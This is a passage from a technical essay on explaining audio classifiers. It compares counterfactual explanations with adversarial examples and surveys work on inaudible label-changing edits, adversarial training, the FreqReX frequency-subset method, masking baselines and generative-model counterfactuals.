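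His own proposal, in the last row of the table, is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may have a right or a wrong label. A classifier that is never wrong would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals. For a handwritten 3, the counterfactual could be a 9 that looks much like it and is correctly labeled, as long as no input with another label is nearer.

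Freiesleben's second, less important distinction is that a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. An attacker may prefer a larger change because larger changes tend to fool other models too. Unnecessary changes make an explanation misleading. If the counterfactual for a rejected application is an approved one that also lists a different gender, the applicant may wrongly conclude that gender mattered.

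His test sorts all three clips as most people would want. It also explains why searches on images and sounds find so many mistakes. Real recordings fill a tiny part of the space of possible sample values, so the nearest point with another label probably lies where the classifier had no training examples.

However, a change that causes a misclassification can still be a useful explanation. Kereliuk and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which tempo changes of at most 6% reduced a rhythm classifier's performance to chance. A slightly faster dance track sounds natural and keeps the same rhythm, so the new label is wrong and the track is adversarial by Freiesleben's test. The change is still a good explanation, because anyone can hear that the track is a little faster and understand what changed. By Freiesleben's definitions, one sound can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example,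 as the inaudible clip would be if no smaller change worked. Such a sound may still not explain anything, because he requires a counterfactual explanation to be understandable to a person.

### What an inaudible change can explain

The argument that an inaudible change explains nothing to a listener has three premises:

1. To understand from a pair of sounds why one is "calm" and the other "sad", a person has to notice some difference between them.
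2. A person who only listens can notice only audible differences.
3. The difference between these two sounds is inaudible.

So a listener cannot learn from the pair why the label changed. This conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is true by construction, but the other two can be disputed.

The second premise applies only to people who just listen. Someone could also amplify the difference, plot it or describe it in words, which helps if the description is meaningful, as "the change adds energy above 8,000 hertz" is. Browne and Swift think meaning is what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, since people understand income but can make little of waveform samples. Freiesleben replies that this can't be the definition, since researchers have built adversarial examples for loan data, which has meaningful columns, and useful counterfactuals for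 images. He is right about the definition, but Browne and Swift still identify what a listener lacks, which is a meaningful description of the change.

The first premise is a little too strong. A listener who hears no difference between two sounds, but is told that their labels differ, learns that the label depends on something they can't hear. However, the difference in labels could have many different causes, and this pair of sounds alone doesn't tell the listener which one is responsible.

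An inaudible counterfactual may still be useful to an engineer, because it shows that the model responds to something people cannot hear, which the engineer can then remove. *Dompteur* (2021) filtered a speech recogniser's input to remove sound that the human ear would miss, along with everything below 200 or above 7,000 hertz. A listening test confirmed that changes then had to be audible to fool the recogniser.

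The engineer still can't be sure that the inaudible change shows what the classifier used to label the original recording, because researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben describes several theories. One is that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people ignore. If so, the classifier probably relied on those patterns for the original recording too. Another is that adversarial examples lie just outside the range of real data, where the classifier is unreliable. In that case, the change may have revealed a weakness that played no part in the original label.

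### Music that changes genre

Kereliuk and colleagues were among the first to test these ideas on music. Their networks sorted 30-second excerpts into ten genres. One network classified each 46-millisecond slice separately, and a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) classified stretches of about 2.35 seconds. The researchers looked for small changes that would give an excerpt a chosen label, correcting the spectrogram at every step to keep it close to one that real audio could produce.

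For ten excerpts, including Rossini's *William Tell* overture and the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses", they tried to obtain every genre label in turn and succeeded in all but one case. When the network had to be at least 50% confident, the music was on average 34.5 dB stronger than the change, which means the change had about 1/2,800 of the music's energy. Requiring 90% confidence reduced the average difference to 26.8 dB, or about 1/480 of the music's energy.

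These changes were perceptible, unlike those in the image studies that inspired the work. Kereliuk and colleagues describe a very slight audible distortion that left the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments unchanged. In the table, the results therefore belong with the burst of static rather than the inaudible edit.

One of the changed recordings does offer a partial explanation. The finale of Mozart's Symphony No. 39 was relabelled "reggae" after a change that barely affected its spectrogram at low and middle frequencies but altered it noticeably at high ones. The researchers inferred that the networks relied heavily on the distribution of high-frequency energy. This gives an engineer a specific behaviour to investigate, though it doesn't explain what makes music reggae.

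The convolutional network was harder to fool than the slice-by-slice network. Both normally had an accuracy of 0.63 on a collection of Latin music. When the researchers aimed for a wrong label every time and set practically no limit on the size of the change, the slice-by-slice network fell to 0.03, with changes averaging 37.8 dB below the music. The convolutional network fell only to 0.21, and the changes that fooled it were far larger, at 9.6 dB below the music, or about a ninth of its energy.

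Later work made the changes much harder to hear. In *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, Prinz and Flexer (2020) altered waveforms directly, which avoids creating spectrograms that no sound could produce. Their network recognised 12 kinds of sound, such as accordion, gong and female singing, mostly from isolated notes or solo playing, where there is little other sound to hide a change. The changes, which they describe as almost imperceptible, reduced its accuracy from 0.835 to as low as 0.024. White noise about as strong as their targeted changes, some 42 dB below the music, left the accuracy at 0.79.

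The comparison with white noise shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. A rough calculation explains why. Suppose a clip has 48,000 samples, and the score rises or falls by 1 for each full-scale change in any one of them. Moving every sample by a single step of a 16-bit file (1/32,768 of full scale), always in the direction that helps, shifts the score by

$$\frac{48{,}000}{32{,}768} \approx 1.5$$

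If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only $\sqrt{48{,}000}/32{,}768$, or about 0.007, which is roughly 220 times smaller. A search that follows the gradient finds directions whose tiny effects add up across the many inputs, so the smallest change that alters the label is often inaudible.

### Classifiers that force a larger change

If inaudible counterfactuals come from a classifier's sensitivity to tiny changes, reducing that sensitivity should make them more audible. Adversarial training tries to reduce it. At each training step, it searches for the small change to a sound that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to label the changed sound correctly.

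An invented example with two bird species shows how this might help. The first species has a strong whistle, measured as $+1$, and the second has a weak one, measured as $-1$. The species also differ in 10,000 faint ways, each measured as $+0.01$ for the first and $-0.01$ for the second. A network adds up all the measurements and chooses the label by the sign of the total. For the first species the total is 101, of which 100 comes from the faint differences. Lowering every measurement by 0.011 makes the total negative and changes the label, although the whistle measurement only falls from 1 to 0.989.

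Training the network against the worst possible change of up to 0.02 in each measurement makes the faint differences useless, because such a change can make all of them match the other species. The whistle measurement falls from 1 to 0.98 at worst, so it remains reliable. A network that relies on the whistle changes its label only when that measurement changes by about 1, which a listener would notice.

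Studies of images support this account. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe that when a search alters a picture to raise another class's score, the result is usually a grainy version of the original with an ordinary network, but strikingly resembles the other class with an adversarially trained one. They found the same effect in networks made robust by a different technique, which adds random noise. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training networks so that their gradients matched human perception, which made the networks more robust.

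According to *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), training an image network against very small changes is enough to give it meaningful gradients. The resulting network is not especially robust, but it is about as accurate as an ordinary one. It may therefore be possible to get good explanations while sacrificing less accuracy than a good defence requires.

The evidence for sound is thinner and less consistent. Kereliuk and colleagues tried a quick form of adversarial training on their Latin music networks and gained almost nothing. Accuracy on unaltered music fell from 0.63 to about 0.55. Accuracy on music altered to fool the networks rose from 0.03 to 0.06 for one network and stayed at 0.21 for the other, and the changes needed to fool them were about as large as before. After the adversarial training in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020),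 changing the label took larger changes to the spectrogram, but accuracy again dropped considerably.

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) had better results in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. They trained networks on recordings that focused on particular birds, then tested them on identifying species in general recordings of a habitat. Adversarial training raised average precision on unaltered recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms. It also made the networks more robust to small changes, raising one network's robustness score from 0.74 to 0.89. The gain on unaltered recordings may reflect the mismatch between the training and test recordings, since a network that ignores fragile details loses less accuracy when the microphone and background change.

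These sound studies support the argument that adversarial training can make a classifier harder to fool, and that label changes then tend to require larger edits. They don't establish that a listener would find those edits meaningful. Heinrich and colleagues altered spectrograms, and a robustness score doesn't measure how an altered birdcall would sound. Research on model metamers, synthetic inputs that a network processes in nearly the same way as a real one, hints that larger edits might be meaningful to listeners. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments on vision and hearing in which adversarial training did the most to make metamers recognisable to people, though that result may rest more on images than on sound.

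A listening test would be needed to find out whether adversarial training makes audio counterfactuals meaningful to people. It would compare counterfactuals from two versions of the same classifier, only one of them adversarially trained. If the theory carries over from images, people should hear the adversarially trained version's counterfactuals turn one bird's call into another's. But the larger edits might just sound like louder static.

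## Sufficient and necessary frequencies

The searches described so far start from a whole clip and mostly use the gradient or a neighbouring recording to choose what to change. Kelly and Chockler used a different procedure to change the label of the singer's clip from "calm" to "sad". They first found which frequencies the network needed for its label, by removing frequencies and running the network on what remained, and then looked for a small alteration. Their tool, FreqReX, adapts ReX, the image tool from *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). Both tools use only a classifier's labels and confidence scores, so they work without gradients.

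### Three kinds of subset

Let $\mathcal{F}(s)$ be the set of frequencies in a clip $s$, each with its strength and phase. Let $\mathcal{F}^{-1}(S)$ be the sound that results when only the frequencies in $S$ remain, and let $f$ give the classifier's label. A sufficient subset $S$ satisfies

$$f\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(S)\bigr) = f(s)$$

and no smaller part of $S$ does. A necessary subset $N$ also keeps the label on its own, but in addition

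$$f\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(s) \setminus N)\bigr) \neq f(s)$$

so the clip loses its label when $N$ is missing. Again, no smaller part of $N$ meets both conditions. A complete subset does all this and also gives the classifier the same confidence as the whole clip. In practice FreqReX matches the confidence to two decimal places.

Suppose a detector outputs "siren" whenever a clip contains a tone at 600 hertz, a tone at 900 hertz, or both. In a clip with both tones over a low rumble, each tone alone is a sufficient subset. Removing one tone doesn't change the label because the other remains, so only the pair is a necessary subset. The rumble belongs to none of these subsets, but it would belong to the complete subset if it lowered the detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8.

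"Necessary" usually means only that something can't be missing, not that it is enough. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use the word in this sense and call a set "complete" if it is both necessary and sufficient. The follow-up to the FreqReX paper, on whether one audio model's sufficient subsets also work on others, uses similar names, so the same word has two meanings in papers published three months apart.

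| What the frequencies do | January 2026 name | April 2026 name |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label on their own | sufficient | sufficient |
| Keep the label on their own, and change it when missing | necessary | complete |
| The same, with the original confidence | complete | 1-complete |

The results below come from the January paper and use its names.

### How FreqReX finds them

A set of 240,000 frequencies has $2^{240{,}000}$ subsets, so trying them all is hopeless. There is probably no clever shortcut either. Kelly and Chockler prove that the decision problems behind these definitions are co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves them quickly in every case. FreqReX therefore approximates:

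1. Take the Fourier transform of the whole clip.
2. Remove groups of frequencies, turn the rest back into sound, and run the classifier. Give each frequency a responsibility score according to how its removal affects the label.
3. Start from silence and add frequencies back, beginning with the highest scores, until the classifier gives the original label. These frequencies are the sufficient subset.
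4. Keep adding until the rest of the clip, without these frequencies, gets a different label. This is the necessary subset.
5. Add further frequencies until the confidence matches that of the whole clip.

Responsibility comes from the theory of actual causation, which studies what caused a particular event rather than what causes such events in general. A frequency has responsibility $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other frequencies that must be removed before removing this one changes the label. In the siren clip, removing the 600-hertz tone changes the label only if the 900-hertz tone has already been removed, so $k$ is 1 and each tone has responsibility 1/2. If the siren had only one tone, that tone would have responsibility 1. The rumble has responsibility 0. The tool can only estimate these scores, because calculating them exactly would again involve too many subsets.

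A label that appears at one point in the rebuilding (step 3) may be a fluke, because adding more of the original can take the label away again, at least with image classifiers. Kelly and Chockler show a network that labels a few patches of a photograph "ladybug". Adding a handful of pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, but the network labels the whole photograph "ladybug" again. To make such flukes less likely, FreqReX has two stability rules, according to Kelly and Chockler. One applies to the responsibility scores, and the other requires the label to hold over a chain of steps in the rebuilding. The follow-up study also required at least half of the original confidence.

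The results are still only approximately minimal. If the rumble scored higher than either siren tone, the rebuilding step would add it first and could leave it in the final set unnecessarily.

A second search looks for the fewest frequencies in the sufficient subset, up to a limit of 1,000, that change the label when their amplitudes are shifted. For the clips whose labels changed, a third search repeats the process on short frames of sound to look for a smaller alteration.

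### What one frequency is

The 240,000 frequencies of a half-minute clip run from zero to 8,000 hertz in steps of one thirtieth of a hertz. These steps, called bins, are much finer than the spacing between musical notes. A note that lasts half a second spreads most of its energy over about 4 hertz, or 120 bins. The frequencies in these bins reinforce one another while the note sounds and cancel out before and after it.

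Altering a single bin disturbs this cancellation and adds a steady tone that lasts from the first sample to the last, including any silence before the music starts. An edit to one frequency out of 240,000 is small in the number of frequencies it changes, but it can still be loud, and raising a single bin far enough produces an obvious whistle or hum. Kelly and Chockler report that the change *can* be practically inaudible, which is weaker than saying it usually is.

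### What the experiments found

Kelly and Chockler tested five music genre models on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 half-minute excerpts in ten genres, and three emotion models on RAVDESS, which contains recordings by professional actors. The models are versions of four large pretrained networks: Wav2Vec2, DistilHuBERT, Whisper and AST. Two of the genre models come from DistilHuBERT.

A small share of a clip's frequencies was usually enough to keep its genre label. The smallest average was 0.11%, or about 260 frequencies, for classical music in Wav2Vec2 and for hip-hop in one of the DistilHuBERT models. The largest was 41%, for disco in Whisper. Averaged over the ten genres, each of the five models needed between 8% and 10%, but they differed widely on individual genres. AST needed 8% for disco, and rock took 40% in one DistilHuBERT model but 11% in Whisper. The amount needed therefore depends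 at least as much on the model as on the music. A small share of the frequencies may hold a large share of the sound's energy, because musical notes concentrate energy in narrow peaks.

The figure quoted earlier from the paper's abstract, a label change in 58% of cases from one altered frequency, applies to a single genre model in the detailed results. It is a share of the clips whose label the search succeeded in changing. Wav2Vec2's genre results show that the percentages must be calculated this way, because the search changed the label of only 55% of all clips, but the entry for five frequencies is 69%. The text confirms this for the emotion version of Wav2Vec2. The last column below multiplies this share by the search's success rate, which gives the proportion of all correctly labelled clips that one altered frequency was enough to change.

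| Model | Task | Label changed within 1,000 frequencies | Of these, with one | Of these, with five | With one, of all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilHuBERT, version 1 | genre | 79% | 58% | 72% | 46% |
| DistilHuBERT, version 2 | genre | 78% | 48% | 57% | 37% |
| Wav2Vec2 | genre | 55% | 40% | 69% | 22% |
| Whisper | genre | 82% | 25% | 45% | 21% |
| AST | genre | 48% | 18% | 32% | 9% |
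| Wav2Vec2 | emotion | 99% | 79% | 91% | 78% |
| DistilHuBERT | emotion | 75% | 35% | 55% | 26% |
| Whisper | emotion | 99% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

Averaged over the five models, a single frequency changed the label of about 27% of genre clips. This is roughly half the claimed rate, but it is still a striking weakness.

The emotion models look easier to manipulate, but the search could alter a larger share of their input. The limit of 1,000 frequencies is 0.4% of a half-minute excerpt but about 4% of a three-second voice clip, which has only 24,000 frequencies. Some of the 99% success rates probably reflect this larger allowance. It can't explain why one frequency was so often enough for Wav2Vec2 and so rarely for Whisper, since both worked on the same voices.

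Edits confined to short frames worked almost as often as edits to the whole clip. The total success rates are within about a percentage point of those in the table, so nearly every clip whose label changed under a whole-clip edit also changed under a short one. The search used frames of 256, 512 and 1,024 samples, and the shortest, which last 16 milliseconds, accounted for between 91% and 100% of the successes. These include the "calm" clip that became "sad". Short edits are more useful to a listener or an engineer because they point to a specific moment in the clip, which a tone running throughout doesn't.

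Rounding in an ordinary WAV file erases many of these changes. Kelly and Chockler found that the altered clips kept their new labels when the unrounded numbers were stored as an array, and that common software passes such an array to the network unchanged. An attacker who can supply the array could therefore use the edits. The success rates in the table overstate how often these changes produce a playable counterfactual.

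In another test, Kelly and Chockler averaged the sufficient signals of many clips from one genre into a single sound and ran the model on it. Three of the five models still labeled the average of all 99 classical signals "classical". In 41 of the 50 pairings of model and genre, at least 70% of the signals could be combined without losing the label. Whisper's disco signals could not be combined at all. To a human ear, the mixtures did not sound like any particular genre. Overlaying dozens of pieces blurs their melodies and rhythms but keeps their overall balance of frequencies, so most of the labels probably depended on that balance.

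### Is silence neutral?

All of these subsets depend on the idea that removing a frequency puts nothing in its place. The January paper treats silence as the natural baseline, and silence does seem more neutral than a black pixel in an image, because a blacked-out pixel is a visible dark spot, whereas a frequency of strength zero is absent.

Kelly and Chockler are more cautious in the April paper, where they write that every change FreqReX makes takes the sound out of distribution, meaning outside the range of sounds the model was trained on. They also expect some spectral leakage, in which energy spills into neighbouring frequencies because the Fourier transform treats the clip as one cycle of an endlessly repeating signal.

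Another problem is that a genre model has no label for silence, so it has to assign one of its ten genres even to an empty recording. The January results suggest which genres it might choose. When Kelly and Chockler removed the necessary subset and ran the models on the remainder, the two DistilHuBERT models mostly predicted "hip-hop", "blues" or "reggae", and one predicted "hip-hop" 409 times. Wav2Vec2 and Whisper mostly predicted "classical". AST's predictions were more evenly spread.

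Hip-hop is also the genre for which both DistilHuBERT models needed the fewest frequencies, while Wav2Vec2 and Whisper needed the fewest for classical. The most likely explanation is that the models default to these labels when most of a recording is missing. If so, 260 frequencies are enough for "classical" largely because Wav2Vec2 would label near-silence "classical" anyway, and those frequencies reveal little about the music. Running each model on silence would be an easy way to check.

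Kelly and Chockler found that all three deepfake detectors they tested accept near-silence as "real" speech. If silence already has the original label, the sufficient subset is empty by the formal definition, because no frequencies are needed to produce that label. A necessary subset may not exist either, because even removing the entire input would not change the label. This contradicts Kelly and Chockler's argument that a necessary subset always exists because, in the worst case, it is the entire input.

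The detectors may associate silence with real speech because of their training data. All three were trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and artificial voices. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) reports that the real recordings in its test set begin with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence, and the fake ones with 0.05 seconds. A simple classifier that saw only the lengths of the silences at the start and end reached an equal error rate of 18.8%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly rejected 18.8% of real speech and wrongly accepted 18.8% of fakes. Guessing gives 50%, and the same classifier did no better than that on a second collection, In-the-Wild. The study did not test these three detectors, and a pause before speaking differs from a missing frequency. Still, silence helps distinguish real speech from fake in ASVspoof 2019, so a method that inserts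 silence can't assume that a detector will ignore it.

Other fillings have the same problem. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) applied SoundLIME to a network that detects singing. SoundLIME blanks random parts of a spectrogram and estimates how much each part contributed to the score. The researchers filled the blanks with zeros, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average, or noise. They divided each of eight excerpts into ten parts and listed the three that mattered most with each filling. The lists for different fillings had little in common. Eight excerpts is a small sample, but the researchers had first made sure that SoundLIME gave steady results when repeated with one filling, so random variation is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

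García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) have studied this problem most closely so far, in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*. They tested three networks that recognise 527 kinds of everyday sound, and began by replacing the entire spectrogram of each of 1,100 clips. None of the replacements was neutral. A spectrogram of zeros should have given the networks nothing to recognise. AST labelled it "Silence" with a confidence of 0.61, but gave "Music" 0.27, and one of the other networks gave "Music" 0.19 and "Silence" only 0.04. When the researchers filled the spectrogram with each frequency's average strength, AST labelled 857 of the 1,100 clips as mains hum. Random noise mostly produced "White noise" or "Static".

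They then replaced parts of each spectrogram, in 9,600 random patterns per clip, and followed all 527 raw scores at once. Let $v_0$ be the list of scores for the fully replaced spectrogram, $v_1$ the list for the original, and $v$ the list for a partly replaced one. If a filling merely removed information, bringing back more of the clip would move $v$ along the straight line from $v_0$ to $v_1$. The position along that line is

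$$\tau = \frac{(v - v_0)\cdot(v_1 - v_0)}{\|v_1 - v_0\|^2}$$

and the share of the movement that goes sideways is

$$\frac{\|(v - v_0) - \tau\,(v_1 - v_0)\|}{\|v - v_0\|}$$

With only two labels, take $v_0 = (0,0)$, $v_1 = (10,0)$ and $v = (3,4)$. The scores have moved 5 units, with 3 towards the original (60%) and 4 sideways (80%). The percentages don't add up to 100% because the two movements are at right angles.

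In the experiments, the average sideways share ranged from 41% to 77%, depending on the network and the filling. The part of the movement along the line is about 91% of the movement's total length when the sideways share is 41%, and about 64% when it is 77%. An explanation method that follows only the score of one label misses the sideways part.

Some of this movement may be legitimate, since half of a recording of a dog barking in the rain may really sound more like rain than the whole does. But García-Peguinho and colleagues also found that the main sideways direction was often much the same however much of the clip remained, and that it was specific to each combination of network and filling. This suggests that the filling caused much of the movement. Training on spectrograms with blanked-out strips can help. Two of the networks differed only in whether they had this training. When zeros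 filled the blanks, the size of the sideways movement varied about half as much between different patterns on the same clip for the network that had it.

The same ambiguity applies to FreqReX, although these percentages don't, because it removes frequencies across the whole clip instead of patches of a spectrogram and was tested on other models. When removing frequencies changes a clip's label, the cause may be the loss of those frequencies or the network's reaction to the gap, and the new label doesn't show which.

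One remedy is Kelly and Chockler's multi-context sufficient subset, which has to keep the label under every filling in a chosen set. The fillings can include other images. The equivalent for sound would be to mix the sufficient frequencies of a blues recording into noise, or into a different song, and check whether the label is still "blues". Kelly and Chockler find no natural way to extend necessity similarly.

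A softer approach is to replace yes-or-no conditions with probabilities. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on time series, defines the probability of necessity and sufficiency as

$$\mathrm{PNS}(M) = \mathbb{P}\bigl(\hat{y}^{\,do(M)} = \hat{y},\; \hat{y}^{\,do(\bar{M})} \neq \hat{y}\bigr)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original label, $do(M)$ keeps only the selected part $M$, and $do(\bar{M})$ keeps everything except that part. This is the graded counterpart of a necessary subset in the January sense. Applied to a range of fillings, it would separate a set of frequencies that passes with nine out of ten from one that passes only with silence.

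### From removal to the nearest counterfactual

FreqReX's first stage only removes frequencies, so it can't find an explanation that depends on a sound being absent. Suppose an alarm detector labels a clip "alarm" if it contains either a siren or both a beep and a buzz, and "no alarm" otherwise. A clip with only a beep gets "no alarm". Silence gets the same label, so the sufficient subset is empty, and removing the beep changes nothing. The clip gets "no alarm" because it contains neither a buzz nor a siren.

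Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, work through a classifier with exactly this logic, though without the sounds. They compare several kinds of explanation:

- An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the label, whatever the other features do. Here it is the absence of both the buzz and the siren.
- A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that can change the label when nothing else changes. There are two here, the buzz and the siren.
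- A closest-world counterfactual lists every nearest input with another label. By the number of features changed, it reads "if there had been a buzz or a siren, the label would have been 'alarm'".
- A conjunctive counterfactual states what to change and what to hold fixed, and guarantees the new label whatever happens to the rest. One is "add a buzz and keep the beep", with or without a siren. The other is "add a siren", regardless of the beep and the buzz.

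A sufficient subset is a weaker version of an abductive explanation. Kelly and Chockler prove that the two are equivalent when the subset keeps its label under every setting of the other features. FreqReX checks only the setting where the others are all silent.

A necessary subset is closer to a counterfactual. Removing it changes the clip's label, so the remaining clip is a valid counterfactual, but it is rarely close to the smallest one. The method can only silence frequencies, and it also requires the removed frequencies to keep the original label on their own. A slight adjustment to one frequency might change the label even when the necessary subset contains thousands.

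The later search for altered amplitudes drops both restrictions. When altering one frequency changes the label, the edit is a nearest counterfactual by number of frequencies altered, because no edit can alter fewer. This holds for 46% of clips with the genre model whose labels were easiest to change. An edit that alters five frequencies may not be a nearest counterfactual, because FreqReX adjusts only frequencies in the sufficient subset, and altering a single frequency outside it might have been enough.

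Even an exact result is only one of the nearest counterfactuals, and there may be many. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all of them for decision-tree models with at most 60 features. One prediction had 17,697 of them, and in 428 of 3,755 cases the program had not finished after five minutes. If thousands of frequencies could each turn a clip from "blues" to "rock", naming one as the reason is arbitrary.

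Conjunctive counterfactuals took far less time, averaging about 0.3 seconds for small neural networks. They also changed only about two features on average, compared with about 20 for the method of Wachter and colleagues, which minimises the total size of the change rather than the number of features changed. However, the guarantee was often narrow. For the neural networks, only 17% of the features were free to vary on average, and in 22% of cases the guarantee covered only the changed input. Choosing the changed input more carefully raised the average share of free features to 22% and reduced the share of cases where the guarantee covered only that input to 12%.

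All of these tests used tabular data. The largest network had 60 inputs and 1,121 adjustable weights, while the smallest audio model in the April study has about 8 million weights, and a half-minute clip has 480,000 samples. Even if such a guarantee could be computed at that scale, it would not solve the problem with WAV files. It allows some features to vary freely but holds only if the others keep their exact values, and rounding the samples changes almost every frequency in the clip slightly.

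## Counterfactuals made with generative models

A search that can alter any sample or frequency often finds a change that nobody can hear or describe. Generative models can help exclude such changes. They are networks that learn from many recordings to produce new, similar ones, usually from a short list of numbers called a latent code. If the search considers only sounds that the model can produce, each candidate should sound like a real recording, and the change that alters the label should be one that real recordings could contain.

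The siren classifier from earlier shows the effect. Its score is $0.2H - 0.1L - 5$, and for a recording with $L = 60$ and $H = 50$ the smallest Euclidean change lowered the bass by 2 dB and raised the treble by 4 dB. Suppose that in real recordings the treble band always lies 10 dB below the bass. A generator trained on them would need only one number, the overall level, and could produce only sounds with $H = L - 10$. The score of such a sound is

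$$0.2(L - 10) - 0.1L - 5 = 0.1L - 7$$

which reaches zero at $L = 70$. The nearest sound on offer is therefore 10 dB stronger in both bands. The change is about three times as large as the unrestricted one, but a listener can describe it in a word: the recording is louder.

### Searching among latent codes

The most direct method keeps the objective from Wachter and colleagues but adjusts the code instead of the samples. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, write it in roughly this form:

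$$\arg\min_{z'} \; \ell\bigl(f(g(z')),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, d\bigl(g(z),\, g(z')\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $z$ is the code of the original recording, and $z'$ is the changed code. The term $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target label $y'$. The first step is to find a code $z$ from which the generator reproduces the recording. Some generators come with an encoder that computes this code, while others need a separate search for it. The method then works like the gradient search on a waveform, except that the gradients pass back through both the classifier and the generator, and each step changes the code instead of the waveform.

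A code is much shorter than a recording, so it loses some detail, and $g(z)$ only approximates the original. The distance term compares two generated sounds, so it doesn't count anything lost in the encoding as a change. If the encoder drops a cough, for example, the cough is missing from both. But a person who plays the counterfactual next to the original recording will notice the missing cough and may think its absence caused the new label. A fair comparison uses $g(z)$ instead of the recording, after checking that $g(z)$ still gets the original label.

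Something close to this search has worked on music, although for another purpose. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, wanted to know what excites a single neuron in a network that detects singing in excerpts of 1.6 seconds. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on pop music. A GAN consists of a generator and a discriminator, which learn in competition: the discriminator tries to tell generated examples from real ones, and the generator tries to make that impossible. Theirs turned 128 random numbers into a mel spectrogram of 9,200 values. They then looked for the code that maximised

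$$a(g(z)) + \lambda \log p(z)$$

where $a$ is the raw output of the detector's last neuron and $p(z)$ is the probability of the code under the bell-shaped distribution used in training. The second term keeps the code close to zero, among the values that the generator met most often.

They used the raw output because the probability of singing reached 0 or 1 within a few steps, after which the gradient was almost flat and the search stalled. Cao and colleagues describe this problem as a general weakness of searching latent codes.

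Mishra and colleagues ran the search in both directions from each of four random codes. Searching upward raised the detector's raw output to between 2.96 and 6.1, a probability of singing of at least 95%. Searching downward lowered it to $-6.2$ or less, a probability of at most 0.2%. The excerpts scored as singing had stronger harmonics, little energy below the range of the voice, and few drum hits, while the others had more bass and drums. Informal listening to the resynthesised audio supported this, but the researchers left a proper listening test to later work.

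The two sounds in each pair came from the same code and received opposite labels, so they closely resemble a counterfactual pair, but they don't explain a recording. The search starts from a generated sound, and its objective doesn't keep the result near that sound. With the best setting, the result stayed close only because the search took few, small steps. A counterfactual version would find the code of a given recording and penalise the distance from that code instead of from zero.

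The same experiments show that using a generator does not guarantee natural sounds. With the worst of the 27 settings tested, the search pushed the codes so far that the spectrograms had peak energies about ten times those of real music, and the detector's raw output reached 78.

### Training a converter

A converter is a generator that takes a recording and a target label and returns an altered recording. Once trained, it produces each counterfactual in a single pass through the network. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) demonstrated this approach on images, time series and tabular data.

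Cao and colleagues point out that each new classifier needs a newly trained converter, and that nothing ensures the result lies just across the classifier's boundary. On a set of handwritten digits, their version of latent search obtained the target label 83% of the time, a converter 94%, and their own method 99%, with smaller distortions. Their method moves a code part of the way towards random noise, which removes some of what is specific to the current label, then brings it back guided by the target label. It repeats this until the classifier's answer changes, and needs no gradients from the classifier. They tested it only on images but expect it to work on other data.

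The main example in sound is RexNet, which Zhang and Lim built around their emotion classifier. They wanted a synthetic voice that keeps the speaker and the words and changes only the emotion, which they argue would make comparison easier. In an invented example, a clip is 10 units from a real "sad" recording and 12 from a real "happy" one. The distances look similar because 9 units of each come from irrelevant differences, such as the pace of the reading. Versions of the clip converted to "sad" and "happy" without those differences would be 1 and 3 units away, and the clip would clearly be closer to "sad".

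The converter in RexNet is StarGAN-VC, a GAN designed for turning one person's voice into another's. One generator handles all the emotions. With eight of them, a separate converter for every ordered pair would have meant 56 networks. Training involves a generator $G$, a discriminator $D$ and a classifier $M$. For a clip $x$ with emotion $y$ and a target emotion $\gamma$, the generator has to satisfy four demands:

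- $M$ should label the converted clip $G(x, \gamma)$ as $\gamma$.
- $D$ should not be able to tell it from a real recording.
- It should stay close to $x$.
- Converting it back, with $G(G(x, \gamma), y)$, should recover $x$. This is called cycle consistency.

Cycle consistency discourages the generator from discarding the words or the speaker's identity, because it could not restore them when converting the sound back. It is less effective against needless changes that are easy to reverse, such as raising the pitch of every sad voice and lowering it again. StarGAN trains the classifier $M$ together with the generator, so the generator learns what changes $M$'s label. Anyone explaining a different classifier has to check separately whether that classifier's label changes too.

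Zhang and Lim scored the converted voices automatically, on a fifth of the clips that they had kept out of training, and set them beside real recordings:

| | Converted voice | Real recording | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as the target emotion | 30.7% | 75.7% | 12.5% |
| Classified as the right actor, out of 24 | 60.2% | 96.2% | 4.2% |
| Similarity to the original clip | 0.553 | 1, by definition | – |

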